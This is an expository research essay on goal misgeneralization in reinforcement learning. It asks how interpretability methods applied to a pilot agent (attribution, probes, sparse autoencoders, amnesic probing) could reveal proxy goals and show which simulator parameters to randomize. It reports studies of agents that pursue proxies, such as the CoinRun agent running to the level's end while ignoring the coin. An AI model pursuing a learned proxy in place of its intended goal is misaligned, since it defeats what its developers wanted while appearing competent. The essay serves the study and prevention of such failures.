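# From internal features of trained agents to environment factors worth randomizing

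## How a pilot agent could show what to randomize

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. The environment returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each available action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can read the rule from the network's weights the way a programmer reads code.

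This leaves a gap between what the developer rewards and what the policy learns. If two things always occur together in training, a policy guided by one earns exactly as much reward as a policy guided by the other. A proxy is something that occurs together with the intended goal in training and that the agent may pursue or rely on instead. If the goal and proxy later stop occurring together, the agent may competently pursue the proxy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent can't act competently in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage because the agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. "Goal" describes behavior here, as in *Goal Misgeneralization*,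 where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to an agent when its behavior amounts to doing a certain task well, whether or not the network contains anything like a desire.

A developer who knows the proxy can often break its link to the goal by changing the training environment, but the proxy is hard to identify. One proposal is to train a pilot agent first, on a small scale or for a short time, and look inside its network for the patterns it has learned to respond to. If one of those patterns tracks a proxy, the developer varies the matching part of the environment before the full training run. The difficult step is working out which setting in the simulator's code corresponds to a pattern of activity in the network.

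### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them, some of which move. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

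A program generates each level from a number, the seed, so it can make a practically endless supply of them. Cobbe and colleagues studied how many training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that got a new level in every episode, about two million in all, did best. But the coin was at the far right in every training and test level. Despite their variety, the levels gave an agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, and no test on levels from the same generator could show whether it did.

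Langosco and colleagues ran the missing test by training an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 GPU hours, and then moving the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

It is a little harder to tell how completely the agent ignored the coin, because a character running right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the difference of 3.63 percentage points comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, and they show it jumping repeatedly against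 the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In a separate replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have a small influence. Their scoring differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

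The pattern also appears outside CoinRun. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong agent that reaches the maximum score in training but moves its paddle the wrong way when the experimenters hide the opponent's paddle. The agent had come to rely on the opponent's paddle, which moves with the ball. Language-model agents also rely on cues like this. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to answer factual questions with web search and math questions with a Python interpreter. During training, the factual questions came with a pair of answer tags. When the experimenters appended those tags to a math question, the agent called the search tool.

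### Why not randomize everything?

The usual way to break such a link is domain randomization, which means training on environments whose parameters take random values, so that the agent cannot rely on any fixed value. A parameter is a setting in the simulator's code that controls an environment factor, which is an aspect of the environment such as where the coin lies. The idea comes from robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, they trained an object detector on simulated images with random,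 unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters.

In CoinRun, the obvious remedy seems to be placing the coin at random. Langosco and colleagues found that doing this in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. This raises the question of why we would need a pilot agent, rather than randomizing every setting in the simulator.

More variety in training makes learning harder. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on simulated control tasks at five levels of randomization. The lowest level had no variation. At the highest, a body's mass could be anything from half to 1.8 times its normal value, limb length could change by up to 20% either way, and friction, damping and motor strength also varied widely. Broader training did not steadily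 improve performance in changed conditions. The two broadest settings covered all the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones.

Ranges that are too narrow can also hurt performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking humanoid missed its target forward speed by 0.20 meters per second after training on tuned ranges, 0.27 after training on wide ones, and 0.35 after training on narrow ones. Performance depends on which parameters vary and by how much, and according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), people usually have to choose these by hand for each problem. Overly broad ranges tend to produce timid policies, and *Physical AI* (2026) adds that such policies may still fail in the ways that matter in deployment. Implausible combinations of values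 can also teach the agent to ignore things it should heed, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes as learning the wrong invariances. All of this evidence concerns robots and physical quantities, and moving a coin may well harm performance less than doubling a robot's mass.

Varying a factor only occasionally is not enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly there on the true goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Compared with the best possible policy, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on the distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss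 is at most α. Real training only gets within some ε of the best possible policy. If α ≤ ε, the proxy policy is also that close, so the training objective does not rule it out. In the paper's grid-world games, ordinary domain randomization kept producing goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the games and about 1% in the third. A scheme that varies dozens of settings slightly could easily fall below the threshold for the one setting that matters.

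The deeper problem is that nobody can list everything that might need to vary. Shah and colleagues say the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, and their examples support this. One of their agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Another agent learned to follow a partner that always knew the right route, and it kept following when the experimenters substituted a partner that always took the wrong one. Training needed to vary the episode length in the first case and the partner's competence in the second, and I doubt that either would have been high on a list of things to randomize.

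### What a pilot agent would add

Guessing from experience may not work either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach colored shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to favor shape over color. Their preferences were also orderly. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. So an agent can have a definite proxy that a developer would guess wrong from experience with a similar game. With a pilot agent, the developer can observe the proxy instead of guessing it.

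Finding a proxy in the pilot agent is useful only if the final agent would learn the same one. Brown and Young found that preferences from an early stage of training persisted through a later one, and that reversing the order of two stages could change the outcome considerably. A pilot that skips part of the final agent's training could therefore learn different preferences.

A serious alternative to inspecting the agent's internals is to let an adversary choose the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which the adversary picks levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If the agent chases a proxy, these tend to be the distinguishing levels, so the adversary can find them without anyone knowing what the proxy is. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, but it used an exact calculation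 of the best achievable reward, which a developer will rarely have. With a realistic estimate, it did worse than plain domain randomization in one game. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create some by editing levels, which still required someone to make the right factor adjustable.

The pilot procedure has worked at least once, on a small problem. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. It succeeded every time, but the tree contained no rule for finding the goal. Instead, it kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the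 wall, and avoided stepping into lava. When the experimenters randomized the positions of the goal and lava and retrained, they got a tree that recognizes the goal and solves the randomized grids. Because they randomized both positions at once, the result does not show which change was necessary. They could also read the proxy directly from the policy, in terms of squares and objects that the simulator also uses.

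### From the feature back to the parameter

A neural network has no such list of rules, so getting from a finding to a fix takes more steps. In CoinRun, a parameter in the level generator determines where the coin goes. The generator writes that position into the game state, which records the current positions of the coin, walls, monsters and character. The game draws the state as pixels. The pixels activate internal features, which are neurons, channels or directions in the network's activations that respond to some pattern in the input. The features lead to an action, the action changes the game state, and the loop repeats.

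Inspecting a pilot agent reveals internal features, but randomization changes environment parameters. The developer therefore has to work backward from a feature to the parameter that produced it, and several parameters can produce the same feature. For example, a feature that responds to a tall vertical edge near the right of the screen might result from the wall's position, its texture or the length of the level.

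Worse, the factor to randomize may not be the one the feature responds to. A feature may respond to the end wall when the fix is to move the coin. The two go together only because the generator puts both at the right-hand end. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same structure in driving. Daylight and heavy traffic occur together because of human activity, which the driving system does not observe, and a policy can learn to treat brightness as a sign of traffic. Randomization needs to break the correlation between the two, which requires finding its source.

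Put as an argument, the procedure needs five premises:

1. The proxy leaves a readable feature in the pilot agent, one that existing methods can find.
2. The agent relies on that feature: its behavior changes when someone changes the feature and holds everything else fixed. (In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates future reward and the part that chooses actions turned out to follow different proxies.)
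3. The label is right. The words that a person or a model attaches to the feature describe what it responds to, so that "end wall" does not really mean "any vertical edge".
4. Some parameter matches the feature, in the sense that changing it separates the proxy from the goal. A setting that shifts wall and coin together would be no use.
5. Randomizing that parameter removes the proxy without putting another in its place. If the newly scattered coins always lay on ledges, say, the agent might learn to look for ledges.

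If all five premises hold, a final agent trained with the parameter randomized should no longer pursue the proxy. The following sections test these premises. Requiring all five is demanding, because even if each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the procedure would succeed only about a third of the time.

Randomizing a factor the agent never relied on wastes some training and perhaps loses some precision. A wrong label is worse, because the developer then varies the wrong thing and the agent keeps relying on the proxy, while everyone involved believes it has stopped.

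## What an internal feature is and how it is found

The pilot procedure can begin only if the proxy leaves a feature in the network that existing methods can find. Four kinds of method are in common use, and they differ in what the engineer has to supply and how much work it then takes to get from the result to a simulator parameter.

### Directions in activation space

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. In a layer with d neurons, the activations at one moment form a vector h with d entries. A feature is a direction in the d-dimensional space of these vectors, written as a vector v of length 1. The strength of its response is the dot product v · h, the sum of the products of matching entries. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the feature v = (0.6, 0.8) responds with 5 to the activations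 (3, 4) and with 0 to (4, −3). A single neuron is the special case where v has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Many agents that play from pixels use convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. Each position has its own vector, with one entry per channel, so a feature's response is a map over the screen.

Reading individual neurons would be simpler, but a network can represent more quantities than it has neurons. *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) illustrates this arrangement, called superposition, with five features packed into two neurons. In robot policies, each neuron mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's next move, is spread over several neurons, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal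 Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026).

A feature doesn't have to mean anything under this definition, since even a random direction has a response. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is also only a hypothesis, and methods that look for directions could miss a proxy represented in some other form.

### Synthetic images

Gradient-based visualization constructs an image that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change v · h, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The engineer then has to guess from the synthetic image what the feature responds to. Because the method does not depend on recorded frames, the image could in principle reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

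The method works well on networks that classify photographs, but results on game-playing agents have been inconsistent. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) tests it on agents that had learned Seaquest, a submarine game. One image for an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed, but the images for an agent trained with the older DQN algorithm showed nothing recognizable.

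CoinRun was harder still. In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200, and then examined its network. The network took a single 64-by-64-pixel image as input at a time. Beyond the first layer, gradient-based visualization produced only featureless clouds of color. The team jittered the image during the optimization, penalized extreme colors, changed the quantity they were maximizing, and retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

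Their explanation is that CoinRun does not require much visual ability. The game draws its objects from a few sprites, so a network can recognize a coin or a buzzsaw by a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works on frames from the game, but the optimizer searches among all possible images. Most of those look nothing like the game, so the network's response to them is unpredictable.

The shortcut also failed inside the game. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step, as if a coin had come into view. So even a feature that seems to track the intended goal may instead track a small pattern of pixels that appears alongside it.

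### Attribution with matrix factorization

The same team had more success using recorded frames and calculating which activations mattered. They focused on the value function, the output that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, this amounts to the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay. If A(x) is a hidden layer's activations on frame x and F is the rest of the network, then the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). Attribution divides this value among the activations.

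An obvious way is to multiply each activation by the slope of F with respect to it. But the slope at the current activations can differ from the slope at lower ones. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from zero up to A(x):

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(tA(x)) dt

Here ∇F is the list of slopes, t is the fraction of the way along the line, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The researchers approximated the integral with ten points. The entries of the result add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the network's estimate and its estimate when all the layer's activations are zero. For example, suppose F multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, to give 6. The obvious method assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, while integrated gradients assigns 3 to each, which adds up to the correct total of 6.

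This still leaves a number for every channel at every position in every frame. The team arranged these numbers from a few thousand frames in a table with one row per position in each frame and one column per channel. They separated positive from negative attributions, then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. One holds a few directions in activation space, and the other holds how much each direction contributes at each position. Factorizing attributions instead of activations favors features that affect the output.

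A person names a direction by looking at dataset examples, the image patches that activate it most. The engineer also gets heat maps over the game screen, which show where each feature raised or lowered the estimated chance of success. The team's labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "long left-facing wall", and they later tested two features by editing the network so that the agent could no longer detect them. Such and colleagues had used a similar patch search to check a neuron that responded to submarines in Seaquest. They found no similarly specialized neuron in agents trained with evolutionary algorithms.

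How much of a network a person can interpret also depends on its design. In CoinRun, the team found the clearest features in the third of five convolutional layers, and features elsewhere were much harder to interpret. The original design had 12 convolutional layers, and cutting them to five helped most because it gathered the object detectors in one place. A developer might therefore choose a pilot network that is easy to interpret, but a final agent with a different network might learn a different proxy.

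When two features always appear together, attribution can show a division of credit between them that training did little to determine. In a toy example from the CoinRun paper, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates would be about the same. A heat map would accurately show how either network divides the credit, but a second training run might produce a different division.

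### Probes

A probe starts from a concept that the engineer has chosen beforehand. Suppose the concept is the coin's horizontal position, y. The engineer runs the pilot agent and saves, at each frame, both the activations h and the true value of y from the game state. A linear probe then predicts the position as

ŷ = w · h + b

Ridge regression, which Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, use to read robot actions, picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

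Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the saved frames. The sum measures the prediction error. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a monster is on the screen, a logistic probe turns w · h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h+b)). In both cases w is the direction, and the engineer gets a score for how well the probe predicts the concept on new frames.

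Probes find many features in current robot policies. Many of these policies are vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) studies which action-relevant quantities are linearly separable in such networks. Ahmed and colleagues tested one such policy, π0.5, on a physical robot arm, and a linear probe found every concept on their list in attempts that were not used to fit it. In the part of the network that generates actions, a probe on an untrained copy did no better than chance, so the information there came from training.

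A high score shows that the information is present, but it does not show that the policy uses it. Grant and colleagues could use a policy's late layers to identify, with over 99% accuracy, the type of instruction it had received. Yet the instruction had little effect on most of the policies when the scene alone made the goal clear. π0.5 did the task in 29 of the 30 trials in which it was instructed not to.

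### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large set of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Nobody tells it what the directions should mean. In a slightly simplified version of the formulas that Ahmed and colleagues give, it first calculates a strength for each direction,

f(h) = ReLU(Wh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds up the directions uᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to those strengths:

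ĥ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) uᵢ

Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions to minimize

L(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large strengths, so a larger λ leaves fewer directions active on each input. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower this penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

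The engineer gets a sparse dictionary, which may hold thousands of directions, each with a record of when it was active but no name. Not all of them are useful. In one dictionary from *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), only about 3% of the 32,768 available features were ever active. DuPlessie applied the method to small agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and found fewer readable features, and more dead ones, than work on language models had suggested. The best agents' dictionaries consistently had 400 to 550 features, and DuPlessie suspects that the game may not need more.

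A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still miss information the policy needs. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations of OpenVLA, a robot policy, with the autoencoder's reconstructions while the policy controlled the robot. At layer 16, the reconstructions accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it select the wrong one, and the errors build up. With π0.5, which produces continuous movements, success stayed above 95%. A proxy could be in the fraction of a percent of variance that the dictionary leaves out, so the engineer should run this test before assuming a dictionary is complete.

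### Starting with a name or with a feature

If the engineer probes for a variable that the simulator stores, they can tell which part of the code the result corresponds to. For example, if the agent relies on the direction that represents the coin's position, the engineer already knows which parameter to randomize.

But a probe only detects features the engineer chooses to look for. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, an engineer who had thought to probe for the partner's competence would probably have thought to vary it too.

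Attribution and sparse autoencoders can find a feature that nobody anticipated, but the feature may come with only a dictionary number and a folder of video frames. The engineer then has to name it and find an environment parameter that corresponds to it.

Even the probe's advantage is smaller than it looks when the pilot's training data contain the correlation that worries the developer. In the ordinary CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin always lay next to the end wall, so a probe for the coin's position and one for the wall's position are trained on almost identical target values. Both probes would succeed even if the network tracked only the wall. To tell them apart, the engineer needs frames from levels where the coin has moved, and would think to collect those only with some existing suspicion about the coin.

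Some recent work combines the two approaches by training a dictionary without labels and then matching its features to a list of facts from the simulator. Ahmed and colleagues fix their list before looking at any activations. It includes facts about the present, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl, and about the next action, such as whether the gripper is about to close. For each feature and fact, they calculate precision, the share of the feature's active moments when the fact is true, and recall, the share of the fact's true moments when the feature is active. They name the feature after the fact with the highest recall among those that meet minimum levels of both measures. They keep the name only if its precision is at least 0.9 on new episodes.

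This is a much stricter way to name a feature than watching a few video clips. In OpenVLA, the names remained accurate for starting positions and even a task that the method had never seen. The same rule assigned no names to the network's own neurons or to the dictionary of an untrained copy. But the list has the same limitation as the probe, because a feature that matches nothing on it gets no name and is left out. For someone looking for an unknown proxy, the unnamed features that are often active may be the most interesting ones.

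*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit in a small game-playing agent. The agent sorts colored shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule, which it has to infer from which moves the game accepts. The researchers matched dictionary features to eight concepts, the four shapes and the four buckets. Features with a precision of at least 0.8 covered all the decisions involving each bucket and on average 79% of those involving each shape. However, when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half the time, so the full coverage came with many false alarms. Color was irrelevant to the rule and was not among the eight concepts, so these scores could not have shown whether the agent tracked it.

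### Training variety and readable features

The 2020 CoinRun team noticed that they could read the network best at the level of abstraction where the game varied. The game's generator randomizes the layout of objects, and the readable features detected objects. The early layers seemed to hold memorized color patterns, and the later ones seemed to hold combinations that the researchers could not decipher. The team proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. They reasoned that training does not favor a general feature over a memorized one that earns the same reward.

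To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They scored each feature by how consistently it focused on the same objects and by whether its effect on the value made sense. For instance, a feature that focused on background decoration should not affect the value.

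| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (average of two agents) | Features judged interpretable (average of four ratings) | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

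All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so training performance did not distinguish the readable networks from the unreadable ones. The rise in readability between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is large enough to be credible despite considerable noise in the researchers' judgments. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9%.

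The researchers also acknowledge that a rater could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value curve was, and that they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven. The experiment varied only the number of levels, so it does not directly test the claim about levels of abstraction. That claim rests on the comparison between layers and on the failure of the synthetic images. The evidence for it is mixed, because randomizing the sprites should have made the pictures clearer but did not. The researchers suggest that variety may help only when the task requires the agent to cope with it.

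One agent from this work was trained on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many time steps were left. The features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects. A developer who trained a pilot agent on few levels to save money could find proxies of this kind, which the final agent would never learn, and miss the proxies it would learn.

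### What dictionaries of robot policies contain

In 2026, several teams trained sparse autoencoders on robot policies. These policies mostly learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so the results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. But the networks are far larger than the CoinRun agent and handle more varied tasks.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a new test of the diversity hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They named features by hand, watching videos of the robot to see when each one was active. They then sorted the features into general ones, which respond to a meaningful event across many episodes, and memorized ones, which belong to one episode or scene. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labeled features per dataset sorted the rest, using statistics such as the share of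 episodes in which a feature was active and how often it switched on.

When π0.5 was trained on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, 2.6% of its features counted as general, compared with 10.8% when it was trained on DROID, a dataset with 1,545 tasks. This fits the hypothesis, but DROID is also larger, and each dataset had its own classifier. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

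Swann and colleagues also judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable, or 79%, although the great majority of features in the dictionaries were memorized. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, too little variety made features unreadable, but the two teams had different standards. Swann and colleagues count a feature that is active throughout one particular kitchen scene as interpretable, because a person can tell what it corresponds to. The CoinRun raters would have marked it down for focusing on things that should not matter. The more generous standard is more useful for finding proxies, because the developer wants to know about features that track an irrelevant scene.

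Ahmed and colleagues dispute that most features are memorized. They attribute the finding to Swann and colleagues' methods, which included averaging all the activations for a video frame into one vector and naming features by hand. When Ahmed and colleagues used a separate vector for each image patch, word and part of the action, they found many features whose names still fit in new episodes. Grant and colleagues, who trained more than 520 autoencoders on five policies, offer some support. When they rebuilt π0.5's activations from an averaged version, its success rate fell from 81% to 3%, so averaging clearly destroys something that policy needs, though other policies tolerated it. But a dictionary with thousands of features could contain many that pass the naming rule and still consist mostly of memorized ones, so Ahmed's and Swann's teams may both be right.

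Other teams have tried to name features from the robot's behavior. Jin and colleagues first find key moments in the path of the robot's hand, such as when it stops to grasp, and group similar moments into events. They then rank features by how sharply their activity changes at those events, and a vision-language model can add a description of each event. This takes less work than watching videos for each feature, but it misses anything that doesn't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping.

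In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) select features by outcome instead. For each feature, they take the 30 attempts where it was most active and count the successes. For one feature, 29 of the 30 attempts failed, and the feature was active when the arm was nearly still beside its target. A vision-language model then describes the moments when such a feature becomes active. Selecting by outcome narrows thousands of features to a few associated with failure. In the pilot's training environment, however, a proxy is associated with success, so the search would have to use attempts made under changed conditions.

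*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) again uses a classifier trained on hand-checked examples, to sort features into those that are memorized, those that react to the current situation and those that predict what comes next. A developer could learn from these categories that a policy memorizes, but not which environment factor to vary.

### Reading a factor that never varied

Proxies survive training because something in the environment stays fixed, as the coin's position did in CoinRun. If the diversity hypothesis is right, features are hardest to read at the level where the environment does not vary, so the pilot's network would be least readable where an unknown proxy is likely to be.

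Grant and colleagues describe a similar case. They name features by comparing activity in tasks that involve a concept with activity in tasks that do not. But in the training data each object sits in its usual place, so the object and its location go together in every feature the policy learns. A feature named "soup can" could just as well respond to a spot on the table, and no training episode would show which. When the experimenters moved the basket five centimeters, the policy dropped the soup on the floor.

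The feature's pattern of activity is clear but has two explanations, so the problem is ambiguity more than unreadability. Similarly, walls and coins in CoinRun appear in many positions on the screen, and the 2020 team found readable features for both, but the relation between them never varied. An engineer could therefore see a clear "long left-facing wall" feature in the pilot, notice that it raises the estimated chance of success, and suspect a proxy. This is harder when the proxy is itself a constant, such as a fixed number of time steps. In the network trained on 100 levels, the clue was that the value rose smoothly, while the individual features pointed to background objects.

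A low share of readable features suggests that training lacks variety somewhere. Swann and colleagues similarly propose treating memorized features as a sign that a policy will be brittle. A developer would learn from this that a problem exists, but not which parameter lacks variety.

Adding variety to the pilot's training would probably make the agent easier to interpret, but it could also remove the proxy before anyone notices it, since a small share of randomly placed coins was enough to change what the CoinRun agent learned. It is safer to keep the pilot's training as it is and vary only the frames used to inspect the agent. A frozen agent can play levels with coins in unusual places, and features for the wall and the coin will then respond at different moments. This takes far less compute than retraining, so the engineer can vary many factors, including unlikely ones, but can't test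 factors that the simulator can't change.

None of these studies directly tested whether features are harder to read in agents trained with less variation. An experiment could train two sets of CoinRun agents that differ only in whether the coin moves, then ask raters who don't know which set is which to identify the features for the coin, the wall and the end of the level. If the features were equally readable in both sets, the worry would mostly disappear. If they were harder to read in the agents trained with a fixed coin, the developer would have to rely more on probes and on guesses about what to vary.

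## Whether the agent relies on the feature

Suppose an engineer has found a clear "end wall" feature in a CoinRun pilot. The information may only be present, meaning that someone can tell from the activations whether the wall is in view. The network may also compute with the feature, so that changing it changes later activations. Or the agent may rely on the feature, so that changing it changes what the agent does. Only reliance is a reason to randomize anything, because randomizing is meant to change how the final agent behaves.

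A network can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, an image of a wall leaves traces in many layers, whether or not later layers use them. A network can also use a feature in its computation without changing the agent's behavior. The feature might make an already likely action slightly more likely, or it might affect only an output that isn't used to choose actions.

### What a successful probe shows

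Training a probe does not involve the layers after the activations it reads, so even a perfect score cannot show what those layers do with the information. In one condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the language model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

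Even showing that a feature is present requires a check, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorizing the tags word by word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a difference of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity. Because the flexible probe's selectivity is so low, its high accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

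Later work questioned this measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag is determined by the word, and a language model's activations encode which word they belong to, so a high score on the control task doesn't come entirely from the probe.

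Game-playing agents allow a more direct check. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probes to test whether the agent's activations encoded where it would move later in the episode. These probes did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw game board, so the agent had worked out something that the probe could not easily get from the board alone. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the agent acts on it requires an intervention.

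### Removing the information

The obvious intervention is to delete the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe beat guessing the most common label.

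A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Parts of speech were about as easy for a probe to read, but deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's accuracy fell after the deletion.

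Deleting any direction can reduce accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. First, they deleted the same number of random directions, which reduced accuracy to 56.47% in the part-of-speech experiment. Second, they gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

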